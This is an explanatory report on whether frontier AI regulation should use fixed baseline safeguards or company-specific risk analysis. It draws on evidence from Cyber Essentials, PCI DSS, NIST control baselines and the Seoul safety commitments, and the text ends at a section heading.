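# Baseline safeguards or company-specific risk analysis in frontier AI safety frameworks

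## Fixed safeguards and tailored risk analysis

A regulator of a dangerous technology can require the same minimum protections of every company, or it can have each company study its own risks and choose protections to match. Governments now face this choice over frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. For example, developers test whether a model can break into computers by giving it practice targets to attack, and the machine that runs the test may have a working internet connection. A regulator could require every developer to cut that connection, or only those that conclude from their own analysis that the model could do harm through it.

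Cutting the connection everywhere would be an example of *baseline safeguards*, a fixed set of protections that every covered organisation must have, whatever it concludes from its own risk analysis. Leaving the decision to the developer would be *tailored risk analysis*, in which an organisation assesses its own threats and chooses safeguards to match. Security specialists use the word *control* for a single measure, such as cutting the connection, requiring two-factor login or patching software promptly.

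Both approaches have foreseeable problems. A universal rule costs money even at a developer whose model can barely write a working script, and it hinders tests that need live websites. Under the tailored approach, a developer with a weak security team will probably also produce a weak analysis, with no outside rule to make up for it. A company competing with rivals also has a motive to conclude that its risks are small.

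Cybersecurity regulators have used both approaches for decades, but frontier AI has no comparable record. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes important gaps in the evidence on how well AI safeguards work in real use. It attributes them partly to developers building and releasing models too fast for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions. Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from older industries.

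### Four kinds of requirement

Rules of either sort can take several forms. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, distinguished four after studying seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and patient records, and holding 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They wrote for RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Applied to the test-system question (the wordings are made up), the four look like this:

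| Kind of requirement | What the regulator fixes | How a rule on test systems might read |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive standard | Which measure to take, and how | Run every hacking test on a machine with no route to the internet, and check the block before each run. |
| Outcome-based standard | The result | No model under test may reach a computer outside the test. |
| Risk-informed standard | A link between threat and protection | Match the isolation of the test system to the harm the model could do if it got out. |
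| Hybrid | A minimum, with analysis above or around it | Block outgoing connections in every hacking test. Choose further barriers from your own risk analysis. |

Outcome-based and risk-informed standards are easy to confuse because both leave choices to the company. An outcome-based standard requires the same result from every developer but lets each choose how to reach it. For example, one might disconnect the machine, while another might build a replica of the internet on its own servers. Under a risk-informed standard, the amount of protection required varies, so a developer with a weak model may have to provide very little.

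Both outcome-based and risk-informed duties require the company to justify its security measures. Under outcome-based duties, organisations typically assess their own weak points and write a security plan explaining how each measure meets the objective, which a regulator or outside assessor then reviews. Risk-informed duties also require the company to keep studying the threats, which takes an experienced in-house team. Hybrids were common among the regimes that Mitch and colleagues examined. Some use a fixed threshold to decide who is covered and then state outcomes, such as a rule that applies only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. Others vary the approach by control, with exact instructions for access to systems and looser ones for insider threats.

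The argument for prescriptive standards is mainly that they are clear. Everyone knows what to do, and an inspector can check whether they have done it. One security manager told the RAND team that the detailed American rules for handling classified information were easier to follow for this reason. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, or worried that firms treat them as a checklist and assume that completing it makes them secure. The RAND report gives the example of a university building that stores hazardous chemicals for research. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose much of an open campus, when access checks at that one building would probably be more effective. In such cases, a prescriptive regime can allow a *compensating control*, a substitute measure that meets the same objective as the required one.

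Flexible standards fit unusual cases like the campus without special permission, and they let firms adopt new methods as attacks change. They also give firms room to underinvest, so someone has to review and approve each firm's plans. Reviewers may disagree about how much protection is enough. A regulator overseeing many firms may not have the staff to review all their plans, and small firms often lack the expertise to do the analysis.

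### Threat models in baselines, procedures in tailoring

Fixed safeguards and tailored risk analysis are two ends of a range. Every list of minimum safeguards is based on a *threat model*, a description of who or what might cause harm, by which route and with what resources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is unusually open about the threat model behind its lists. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides three lists of security controls for federal computer systems, for low, moderate and high impact. An agency rates the damage it would suffer if the system's information leaked, was corrupted or became unavailable, then uses the list that matches the highest of the three ratings.

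All three lists assume networked, general-purpose systems with many users, in an organisation with the money and staff to carry out the controls. They do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient intruders who often work for states. NIST tells organisations facing either threat that they will probably need more controls. Even a developer that adopts the high-impact list in full would therefore be relying on a minimum that was not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues doubt that market incentives alone will lead AI developers to protect themselves against highly capable states.

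NIST limits how organisations can tailor their controls. An organisation may drop, replace or add to a control, but it must account for every control on the list, record its reason for each omission, and have responsible officials approve the result. It should not drop controls that federal law or policy requires, and the White House budget office can rule out tailoring for particular controls. Under such a procedure, a developer could leave its test machine online, but a named official would have to approve that decision.

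NIST's "baseline" is a starting point that an organisation may cut back, so it is looser than a strict baseline. This makes the system as a whole a hybrid of fixed safeguards and tailored risk analysis. The practical questions for any regime are whether a company can use its own analysis to lower its protection and who outside the company can object.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

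AI companies have so far mostly taken the tailored approach, through *frontier safety frameworks* that they write themselves. These published policies describe how a developer assesses severe risks from its most capable models and which safeguards it will apply. Most companies build theirs around *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the point where a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Some of the safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Specialists grade that protection by *security level*, based on the strongest attacker it is meant to stop.

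In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, which studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea of such policies to its own work in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework that September. A month later, the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), encouraged other developers to publish their safety policies before the first international AI Safety Summit.

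At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, made a broader promise. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they each agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France. Each company would assess its models' risks throughout their life, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how its safeguards keep the risk below those thresholds. If no safeguard could do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

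So the signatories accepted a common procedure but kept control of its content. They also affirmed a list of current good practices, which is the closest the text comes to setting a minimum. The list includes testing models by simulated attack and investing in cybersecurity for unreleased weights, but it specifies no amounts or particular measures. The commitments do not require anyone to isolate a test system.

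The commitments were voluntary, and compliance was uneven. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, ten months after the summit in France, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, and more than half of those frameworks dated from 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list from about the same time, shows no framework for six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. A company may also rewrite its framework if it explains the change publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026.

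Legislators have begun to refer to these frameworks in law, so their precision matters more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve and found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. Companies had issued fuller versions by mid-2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some of these still had no numerical thresholds or independent audits.

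### Breach outcomes and compliance behaviour

The arguments for fixed safeguards and for tailored risk analysis do not establish which is better at keeping attackers out. Mitch and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion because there was too little public data on the security of organisations under the regimes they studied. Other evidence is narrower, covering single controls or how firms behave under a single rule.

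Some evidence concerns *breach outcomes*, meaning how often organisations with and without a given control come to harm. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) gathers 18 such studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia. Their definitions of harm differ considerably. An insurance claim means that a firm lost something tangible, whereas an infected laptop may cause no such loss because the security team can clean it before any data leaves. Studies of publicly reported breaches miss incidents that never came to light, and surveys depend on what firms can recall and are willing to report.

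Researchers have a similar problem finding out which controls a firm has. They can scan its network from outside, which yields good data but only on the part that faces the internet, or they can send a questionnaire, which covers everything but relies on the firm's own account.

Other evidence, largely from audits and enforcement cases, concerns *compliance behaviour*, which is whether firms do what a rule requires, keep doing it after an inspection, or only appear to. Regimes can rely on *attestation*, an organisation's own signed statement that it meets the requirements, or on *independent verification*, a check by a regulator or outside assessor that the safeguards exist and work. The difference matters a great deal. In more than one of the RAND regimes, auditors found basic safeguards missing at organisations that had assessed themselves.

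Evaluating a security rule requires both breach counts and audits. If firms under the rule suffer as many breaches as firms outside it, the required control may be useless, or the firms may never have installed it properly. An audit can show whether the control is in place, but not whether it hinders attackers.

### Selection effects, confounding and reporting bias

Firms usually choose their own controls, and those that adopt a control tend to differ from those that don't. Suppose a control has no effect. Of 2,000 firms, half have a strong security team and half have a weak one. In a year, 4% of the firms with strong teams and 10% of the firms with weak teams suffer a breach. Strong teams adopt the control 80% of the time, and weak teams 20% of the time.

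| | Firms with the control | Firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong team | 800 firms, 32 breaches | 200 firms, 8 breaches |
| Weak team | 200 firms, 20 breaches | 800 firms, 80 breaches |
| All firms | 52 breaches (5.2%) | 88 breaches (8.8%) |
| Reported, if weak teams miss half of theirs | 42 breaches (4.2%) | 48 breaches (4.8%) |

The adopters have 41% fewer breaches, but the control did not cause the difference. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when organisations that adopt a measure already differ from those that do not. Team quality is a *confounder* because it influences both whether a firm adopts the control and whether it suffers a breach. A researcher who compared only firms with strong teams would find a 4% breach rate both with and without the control, showing that it has no effect. But this comparison requires a measure of team quality, which a scan of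 the firm's web servers may not provide.

The last row of the table shows *reporting bias*, which arises when the chance that a breach enters the data depends on the kind of firm that suffered it. The breaches are the same as before, but most of the gap has gone. Reporting can also distort how effective a rule appears. If a regulator makes firms monitor their networks, the firms will find intrusions they would otherwise have missed, so the reported number may rise even as the true number falls.

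In ransomware data that Woods and Seymour reviewed, 69% of victims with multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. The difference is probably due to confounding, since a second login step has no obvious way to help a firm restore its files. More likely, firms with multi-factor login are better run in general, and so recover better.

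Confounding can also make a good control look bad. Financial firms invest heavily in the leading controls but still fall victim often because criminals target them more. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) shows how simple statistics can link higher security spending, or even installing updates, with more break-ins. Once researchers account for each firm's threat and exposure, indicators of good security help explain which firms suffer fewer break-ins.

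None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, which would have removed the selection effect by assigning the control at random. Woods and Seymour trust a correlation more when it recurs across several studies and fits what engineers know about how attacks work. That seems sensible, but it cannot correct for unpublished results. A vendor that tests its own product is unlikely to publish a failure, and researchers favour controls they can observe from outside a firm.

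Compliance data has selection effects. Understaffed regulators often audit firms that have already drawn complaints or reported a breach, and those firms probably comply less than average. Self-assessments tend to overstate compliance. The same industry can therefore show a high failure rate in targeted audits and a high pass rate in self-assessments in the same year.

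## Cyber Essentials: five required controls

Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme that began in June 2014, is close to a pure baseline. A hotel and a bank must have the same five controls to be certified. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, owns the scheme. The company IASME runs it through about 380 licensed assessment firms.

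The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired a consultancy, Pye Tait, to evaluate the scheme. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes the controls roughly as follows:

| Control | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Expose only secure and necessary network services to the internet |
| Secure configuration | Set up computers and devices to reduce weak points and run only the services they need |
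| User access control | Give accounts only to authorised people, with access only to what each of them needs |
| Malware protection | Stop known malware and untrusted software from doing damage or reaching data |
| Security update management | Fix known security flaws wherever a fix exists |

For the basic certificate, an organisation completes an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it off, and an assessor reviews the answers. For the higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Testing can expose faults that an honest self-assessment misses. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, concluded from its self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements, but its IT manager told the evaluators that the Plus assessment then found more to fix.

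NCSC's 2025 brochure *Cyber Essentials* gives a failure rate of 1.1% for applicants, but this is hard to interpret because assessors can tell applicants what to fix before the formal assessment. The rules have since become stricter, and Kehoe's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials' new rules* (2026) warns firms about automatic failure.

The scheme is voluntary for most British organisations. The main exception is suppliers to central government, which need a certificate for contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. Some large companies also demand it. Hewlett-Packard required it of about 600 British suppliers, and St James's Place, a pensions and life insurance company, asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to get the Plus version.

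### One assumed attacker

The list of controls is based on real attacks. Chris Ensor, a deputy director, writes in his introduction to the NCSC brochure that government specialists had investigated attacks on several large organisations. They judged that the attackers were capable but had used ordinary techniques, and that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

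To check that these were the right five, the specialists chose a single threat model, an attacker who comes from the internet and uses publicly known tools. Industry groups suggested many more controls. The team considered whether each would make a tangible difference against that attacker, knowing that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow, and kept the original five.

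The choice of attacker explains some otherwise odd omissions, such as backups. Backups are among the most useful things a firm can have after a ransomware attack, but they do little to keep the attacker out, and the scheme covers only prevention. In April 2026 the government was asked in Parliament to add them. In reply, the minister discussed the government's work with insurers (Narayan 2026, *Cybersecurity*).

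DSIT accepts that the controls do not address advanced, targeted attacks and advises organisations that face such attacks to consider additional measures. The scheme therefore allows tailored risk analysis above the minimum, but nobody checks whether a certified organisation does any.

Fixed rules have also proved awkward for some large organisations, which can have legitimate reasons for not using a particular control. The NCSC has been testing a separate route for them, called Pathways. An applicant must show that its alternative measures, in effect compensating controls, still make it resilient to an attack with commonly available tools.

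### The test against 200 vulnerabilities

The best technical evidence comes from *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), a study sponsored by the British government. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the 10,488 software and hardware flaws listed in a public database over two years. They then studied four real small or medium-sized businesses: a finance firm, a specialist scientific service, a web developer and a hotel business. For each flaw, they worked out whether it applied to any of the four and whether the five controls would deal with it.

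They did this by reviewing network designs and settings and by interviewing staff, because a simulated attack might have disrupted the businesses. Two researchers made each judgement independently. Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one business:

| Effect of the five controls | Flaws | Share of the 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

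The first two rows add up to 98.5%, but in 38 of the 40 cases marked "partly", the business would remain exposed until the software or hardware maker released a fix. The two cases the controls could not help with were flaws built so deeply into a product that the only remedy was to replace it.

The comparison between the four businesses matters more to the argument about baselines than the headline result. The businesses had very different networks and needs; the web developer, for instance, had to keep many old browsers to test customers' sites. Yet the controls fully mitigated a similar share of flaws in each business, from 62% to 72%. This is some evidence that one list can suit quite different firms, at least against this type of attacker, although Such and colleagues warn against generalising from four cases.

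### The 2024 evaluation

The DSIT evaluation relied on users' opinions and did not measure attacks. Pye Tait collected 606 survey responses from organisations with current or lapsed certificates, interviewed 33 of them, and surveyed a comparison group of 516 organisations that had never held one. The assessment firms passed on the survey link to certificate holders, so nobody knows how many received it. Only 6% of the organisations that Pye Tait telephoned for the comparison group took part. Pye Tait weighted the results by size and nation but did not otherwise match the two groups.

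Among users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. This is weak evidence that the controls work, because users could be overconfident. Organisations without certificates reported similarly high understanding and confidence about security, and the evaluators put this down to overconfidence.

The evaluators also asked users how far they would have adopted each control if they had never become certified. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If accurate, these answers mean that certification changed very little, but some users probably overestimate what they would have done. An interview with one large company supports this. Its representative said that without the scheme, nobody would have been monitoring the company's 500 to 600 machines that were nearing the end of their life.

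The survey included 53 organisations without Cyber Essentials that were certified to ISO 27001, an international security standard under which an organisation selects controls through its own risk assessment. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. A few may have had good reasons for leaving something out, but this small result suggests that a certified risk process does not reliably lead organisations to adopt baseline controls.

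### Where the 92% figure comes from

Ministers usually defend the scheme by citing an insurance statistic that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a ministerial speech from October 2024, Clark presented the statistic as proof that the scheme improves security. By January 2026 the wording had become causal. Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the scheme was "shown to reduce" the likelihood of a claim by 92%.

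The 92% figure appeared in September 2024 in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, without an explanation of how it was calculated. Two months later, in the NCSC blog post *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W attributed it to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the insurer is the British arm of AIG, working through the broker Sutcliffe & Co. Only UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million qualify, and the policy pays at most £25,000. If the 92% comes from these policies, it covers small organisations with little insurance and no large companies.

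The underlying data appear to be unpublished. None of the official statements gives the number of claims or policies, or mentions any adjustment for firm size or for a firm's security before certification. The government may not have the numbers. In an undated written answer on Parallel Parliament, it said it did not hold the number of payouts because the insurance was a commercial arrangement. Narayan (2025) told Parliament in December that the government also had no data on whether certified organisations had reported incidents.

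The comparison group for the certified firms is also unclear. For an earlier version of the statistic, DSIT described it as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. That rules out differences in policy terms, but the policy comes free with the certificate, so uncertified organisations should not have it. Perhaps the insurer also sells the same cover separately. If so, certified firms may be less likely to claim than firms that paid for the policy, because they may forget they have it or claim on a larger policy instead. Some certified firms told the evaluators that they already had higher cover elsewhere.

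The earlier version put the reduction at 80%, based on claims from 2022, and before that NCSC (2022) had put it at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. The simplest explanation is that each figure uses a newer batch of claims, but no official source explains the change. If uncertified firms made 100 claims per 10,000 policies, certified firms would make 40 with a 60% reduction, 20 with 80% and 8 with 92%. The same five controls are unlikely to have improved that much in two years. Small numbers of claims, a different comparison group or a different mix of firms are more plausible reasons. Westminster Brief's *Improving cyber resilience* records a minister still quoting the older 80% figure in the House of Lords in May 2025.

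### Self-selection, patching and adaptive attackers

Even with full data, the insurance comparison would have a selection effect, because careful firms are more likely to certify. The DSIT survey gives some support for this. Users rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never certified, and 76% of users had taken precautions beyond the five controls. Certification may have caused some of that concern, but the groups probably differed to begin with.

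St James's Place partly avoids this problem because it asked its whole network to certify instead of relying on the keenest firms to volunteer. It reports about 80% fewer security incidents. The published statements give no incident counts and no comparison with similar firms outside the network, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the drop.

Such and colleagues avoid self-selection by studying flaws instead of firms, but they assume that each business follows the rules almost perfectly and installs every patch promptly. Much of their result depends on this assumption, because patching contributed to more mitigations than any other control. In practice, people put off updates, and annual assessments cannot show what happens in between. *Mind the security gap*, an academic study of the scheme, notes several high-profile break-ins at certified organisations and examines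 how even an unsophisticated attacker might get past the controls.

The study's random sample also gives every flaw equal weight, but attackers choose their methods. An intruder needs only one flaw that works and will look among the 42 that the controls did not fully mitigate. The study also left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks. The break-ins that inspired the scheme have a similar weakness as evidence, because those capable attackers may have used ordinary tools only because they were enough. The five controls would have stopped the attacks as they happened, but the same people might have come back with better tools.

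A firm that has the five controls and keeps them working closes most of the known holes that an attacker with public tools could use from the internet. This claim covers a narrow threat, but it is fairly solid because it rests on how the attacks work and so does not depend on which firms volunteer. How many breaches the certificate prevents is unknown, and the 92% should not be used as an estimate.

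### Take-up of a voluntary baseline

A baseline also has to reach the firms that need it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, under 1% of the more than 5 million that could have. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a record 61,430 certificates for the year to June 2026, but this counts every Plus holder twice, because Plus requires the basic certificate first. Of these, 46,245 were basic certificates, still under 1% of all private businesses.

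Many of those businesses are one person working alone. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis by a security company, compares the certificates with the number of businesses that have employees and finds an overall rate of 3.3%, with large differences by size:

| Employees | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 45.6% | 51.6% |
| 50 to 249 | 20.2% | 23.8% |
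| 10 to 49 | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Under 10 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

These rates may be somewhat too high, since one organisation can hold several certificates, but some firms use the controls without getting certified. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses said they had controls in all five areas, though nobody checked their answers.

The voluntary scheme has therefore spread furthest among large companies, which are the most likely to have security staff already. The small firms that could benefit most from a ready-made list have mostly not certified. About 29% of certificates in the latest year followed a requirement from a contract, regulator, insurer or grant provider. CyberSmart thinks outside pressure accounts for a larger share than that, because many firms that certify "voluntarily" do so to reassure customers.

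DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials in November, which cuts the price for small and medium-sized firms to £80 to £125 before tax. Some suppliers to large companies will pay nothing. The full price was about £320 to £500, so the fee may not have been the main obstacle to uptake. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a defence think tank, told The Record in 2024 that the government had relied on incentives without penalties. He also doubted that making the scheme compulsory for everyone would be worth the cost of enforcement.

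## The payment card standard: detailed rules and lapsing compliance

Cyber Essentials is optional for most British firms, but any business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. This standard, first released in 2004, is also a baseline but is far more detailed. A council formed by Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB maintains it.

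The card brands enforce the standard through banks. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) write in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* that a merchant must show its bank that it complies or risk losing the account through which it takes card payments. The bank must in turn show the card brands that it complies or risk losing its membership.

Most of the other costs of non-compliance come only after a breach. A card brand may then fine a merchant whose non-compliance led to the breach. Card issuers also charge for replacing customers' cards, according to Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017). No US federal law requires compliance, although a few states refer to the standard in their own laws. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for giving false answers in an assessment.

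### Twelve requirements and how firms prove them

Version 4.0.1 of the standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), runs to more than 290 pages. It has twelve requirements, each with many specific duties. The examples here are typical:

| Requirement | One of its duties |
|---|---|
| 1. Network security controls | Block direct public access from the internet to card data systems |
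| 2. Secure configurations | Change the default settings that came with the product |
| 3. Stored account data | Delete card security codes once a payment has gone through |
| 4. Encryption in transmission | Never send unprotected card numbers by messaging services |
| 5. Malicious software | Run anti-malware software on systems that need it |
| 6. Secure systems and software | Install critical patches within a month |
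| 7. Access by need to know | Give staff access to card data only if their job requires it |
| 8. User identification | Remove departing employees' access immediately |
| 9. Physical access | Inspect card terminals for tampering |
| 10. Logging and monitoring | Review security logs daily |
| 11. Regular testing | Scan for vulnerabilities every quarter |
| 12. Policies and programmes | Keep a plan for responding to a breach |

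Merchants that handle more card payments face more outside checking. Every merchant fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and has a company scan its internet-facing systems each quarter. Merchants with more than about six million transactions a year also need an on-site audit, in which an assessor examines settings and patches and interviews staff. The audit may be optional for those with between one and six million.

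Most merchants are small, so nobody audits them on site, and the scan can confirm little of what they attest to. The most comprehensive merchant questionnaire has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of them.

### Compensating controls and the customised approach

A firm can depart from the standard's text in two ways. The older way is to use a compensating control, a substitute safeguard for firms with a legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written. The firm must analyze the risk of not meeting the requirement and show that the substitute sufficiently reduces it. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, the firm must document the substitute every year and an assessor must validate it.

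Version 4, which replaced version 3.2.1 in March 2024, added the *customised approach*. Most requirements now state an objective, which a firm may meet with a control of its own design even if it could follow the requirement as written. A shop whose old tills cannot run anti-malware software might put them on a separate network as a compensating control, whereas a retail chain with a good security team might use the customised approach to lock its tills so that they run only approved programs.

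This is tailored risk analysis within a prescriptive standard, and it places a heavy burden of proof on the firm. According to WithPCI, a firm must carry out a *targeted risk analysis* for each requirement it customises, get senior management to approve the documents and repeat the analysis at least once a year. It must also test the control and keep evidence that it works. The standard has no ready-made test for a control a firm has designed itself, so the assessor must devise one.

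The PCI Security Standards Council advises in *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* that the customised approach works best for firms with robust security processes and strong risk management. Firms that assess themselves cannot use it, according to Schellman, an assessment company. McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* notes that some rules allow no customisation, such as the ban on keeping sensitive authentication data (security codes, for example) after a payment. Tailoring is therefore open mainly to firms that can do the analysis well and have an outsider to check it.

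### Full compliance at interim assessments

Verizon, the American telecoms company, has published compliance figures since 2010. It also sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in firms worrying about lapses. Verizon (2024) advertises more than 100 assessors and a business going back to 2002.

The figures come from interim assessments, done some months before the annual one. Nearly all of the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so the results show how many kept their controls in place. An organisation counts as fully compliant only if every applicable control is in place.

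| Year | Fully compliant | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The 2016 figure was a peak, up from 11.1% in 2012. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) attributed the drop to 27.9% to a lack of long-term strategy and commitment from business leaders. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the latest figure, 14.3%, and attributes part of the fall to the work of moving to version 4.

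The decline is probably less dramatic than it looks. More organisations fell short, but the average share of controls they were missing dropped from 13.0% in 2016 to about 5% in 2023.

The sample also changed. Verizon began including other companies' assessments with the 2018 data, and those assessments also showed lower compliance. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* put the number of new assessments at about 400 a year around 2017. Verizon's published totals for later years imply only about 35 in 2022 and 65 in 2023. Still, in every year since 2012 except 2016 and 2017, more than half of the organisations had let something lapse.

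Part of the reason is that a firm must meet all twelve requirements at once. If it meets each one 90% of the time and lapses are independent, it meets all twelve only 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the time. The 2019 figure is almost the same, but only by coincidence, because real lapses are not independent. In 2016, the share of organisations meeting each requirement ranged from 71.9% to 93.5%. Multiplying the twelve rates gives 9.5%, far below the 55.4% that were actually compliant. For 2023, the same calculation gives about 1%, compared with an actual 14.3%. Lapses evidently cluster in the same firms, so an inspector who finds one has good reason to look for more.

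### No compliant firm in nearly 300 breaches

Verizon also investigated nearly 300 thefts of payment card data between 2010 and 2016 and reported that none of the organisations was fully compliant when the breach happened.

Chance alone cannot explain this. If compliance made no difference and 28% of firms were compliant at any time, about 84 of 300 breached firms should have been compliant. The probability of finding none would be 0.72³⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴². Even at the 11.1% compliance rate from 2012, it would be less than one in a quadrillion. Either compliance protects firms almost perfectly, or the breached firms were unusually bad at security in general, or the investigators applied a stricter test than the assessors.

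The investigation after a breach was almost certainly a stricter test than the routine assessment. An assessor typically spends a week or two checking a sample of systems and passes the firm if no violation turns up. An investigator already knows that someone got in and traces how they did it. The standard has hundreds of detailed requirements, so the investigator will nearly always find one that the firm had neglected. An equally thorough search might also find one at a firm that had not been breached, but nobody pays for such a search.

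Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) gives details of breaches from 2016 to 2018 that fit this explanation. In 28.7% of the investigations, Verizon could not identify a particular requirement whose violation had caused the breach. Of the breached organisations, 75% failed the requirement on physical access, compared with about 15% of organisations at interim assessments in 2016. Physical access controls do little to stop remote intrusions, so the gap probably reflects tougher inspection or badly run firms more than a cause of the breaches.

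Verizon wrote in the same publication that it had never investigated a breach at a firm that was "truly" compliant, even if the firm had a signed attestation. This claim could be called circular, because if a breach is enough to show that a certified firm was not truly compliant, no breach can count against the standard. The retailer Target, for instance, was certified as compliant when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013. Verizon's finding is not quite true by definition, because an investigator has to identify an actual violation, but violations are easy to find with a standard this long.

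The council takes a more modest position. Its chief technology officer, Troy Leach, said in an interview, *Council CTO on Verizon's Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2017), that compliance confirms a reliable defence only at the time of assessment and has to cover every relevant system. Some breaches start in systems that nobody assessed, such as a wireless network the firm should have included. Leach's account is a reasonable explanation of how certified firms come to harm, but it also makes a certificate weak evidence of a firm's security six months later.

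A fairer test would compare breached firms with ordinary ones. Verizon's first report, as described in the news article *Verizon* (Prince, 2010), came closest. Breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than Verizon's ordinary clients, of whom 22% were compliant when first examined. If the comparison refers to full compliance, about 11% of the breached organisations were compliant, which is much less striking than zero. Even this difference may partly reflect a selection effect.

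### Six scanners and a flawed online shop

Certificates can be wrong on the day a firm receives them. Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop, put 35 security flaws into it and ordered scans like any other customer. A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and the shop was supposed to fix 26 of those before it could pass. Six scanners completed the test, including four approved by the council. The researchers fixed only what each scanner told them to fix, then had the shop scanned again for certification.

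All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The strictest certified it with 7 of the 29 flaws remaining, the other three approved scanners with between 15 and 18, and the two unapproved scanners with 20 and 25.

Some of these failures were technical. None of the six scanners detected that the shop sent login details unencrypted, or that an attacker could insert database commands through its login forms. Each scanner sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, but flaws in web applications are hard to find from outside. Other failures were due to leniency. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required a fix. Five of the six broke the guidelines by letting through flaws they had found.

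Merchants choose and pay their scanners, so a lenient scanner may win more business. In 2007, Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security, an approved scanning company, said in eWeek's *Security Experts* that some customers had disputed the severity of their security flaws because they needed to pass, and that WhiteHat had sent them to a vendor it expected to be more lenient. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns or removes scanners after feedback from customers.

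The scans had some value, since every scanner required at least three fixes before passing the shop. Six scanners is also a small sample, and the study did not cover on-site audits.

The researchers then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that take card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They could not confirm that each site had passed a scan, but they assumed that most had, because banks require it. The 86% figure depends heavily on the 63% of sites that loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. Only 14% sent sensitive information unencrypted, and 5% exposed a database.

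But unchecked scripts are dangerous. In 2018, attackers used malicious scripts on an airline's website to capture customer data from 380,000 transactions. Version 4 of the standard added specific duties for scripts on payment pages, but it did not take effect until 2024.

### Keeping controls in place between assessments

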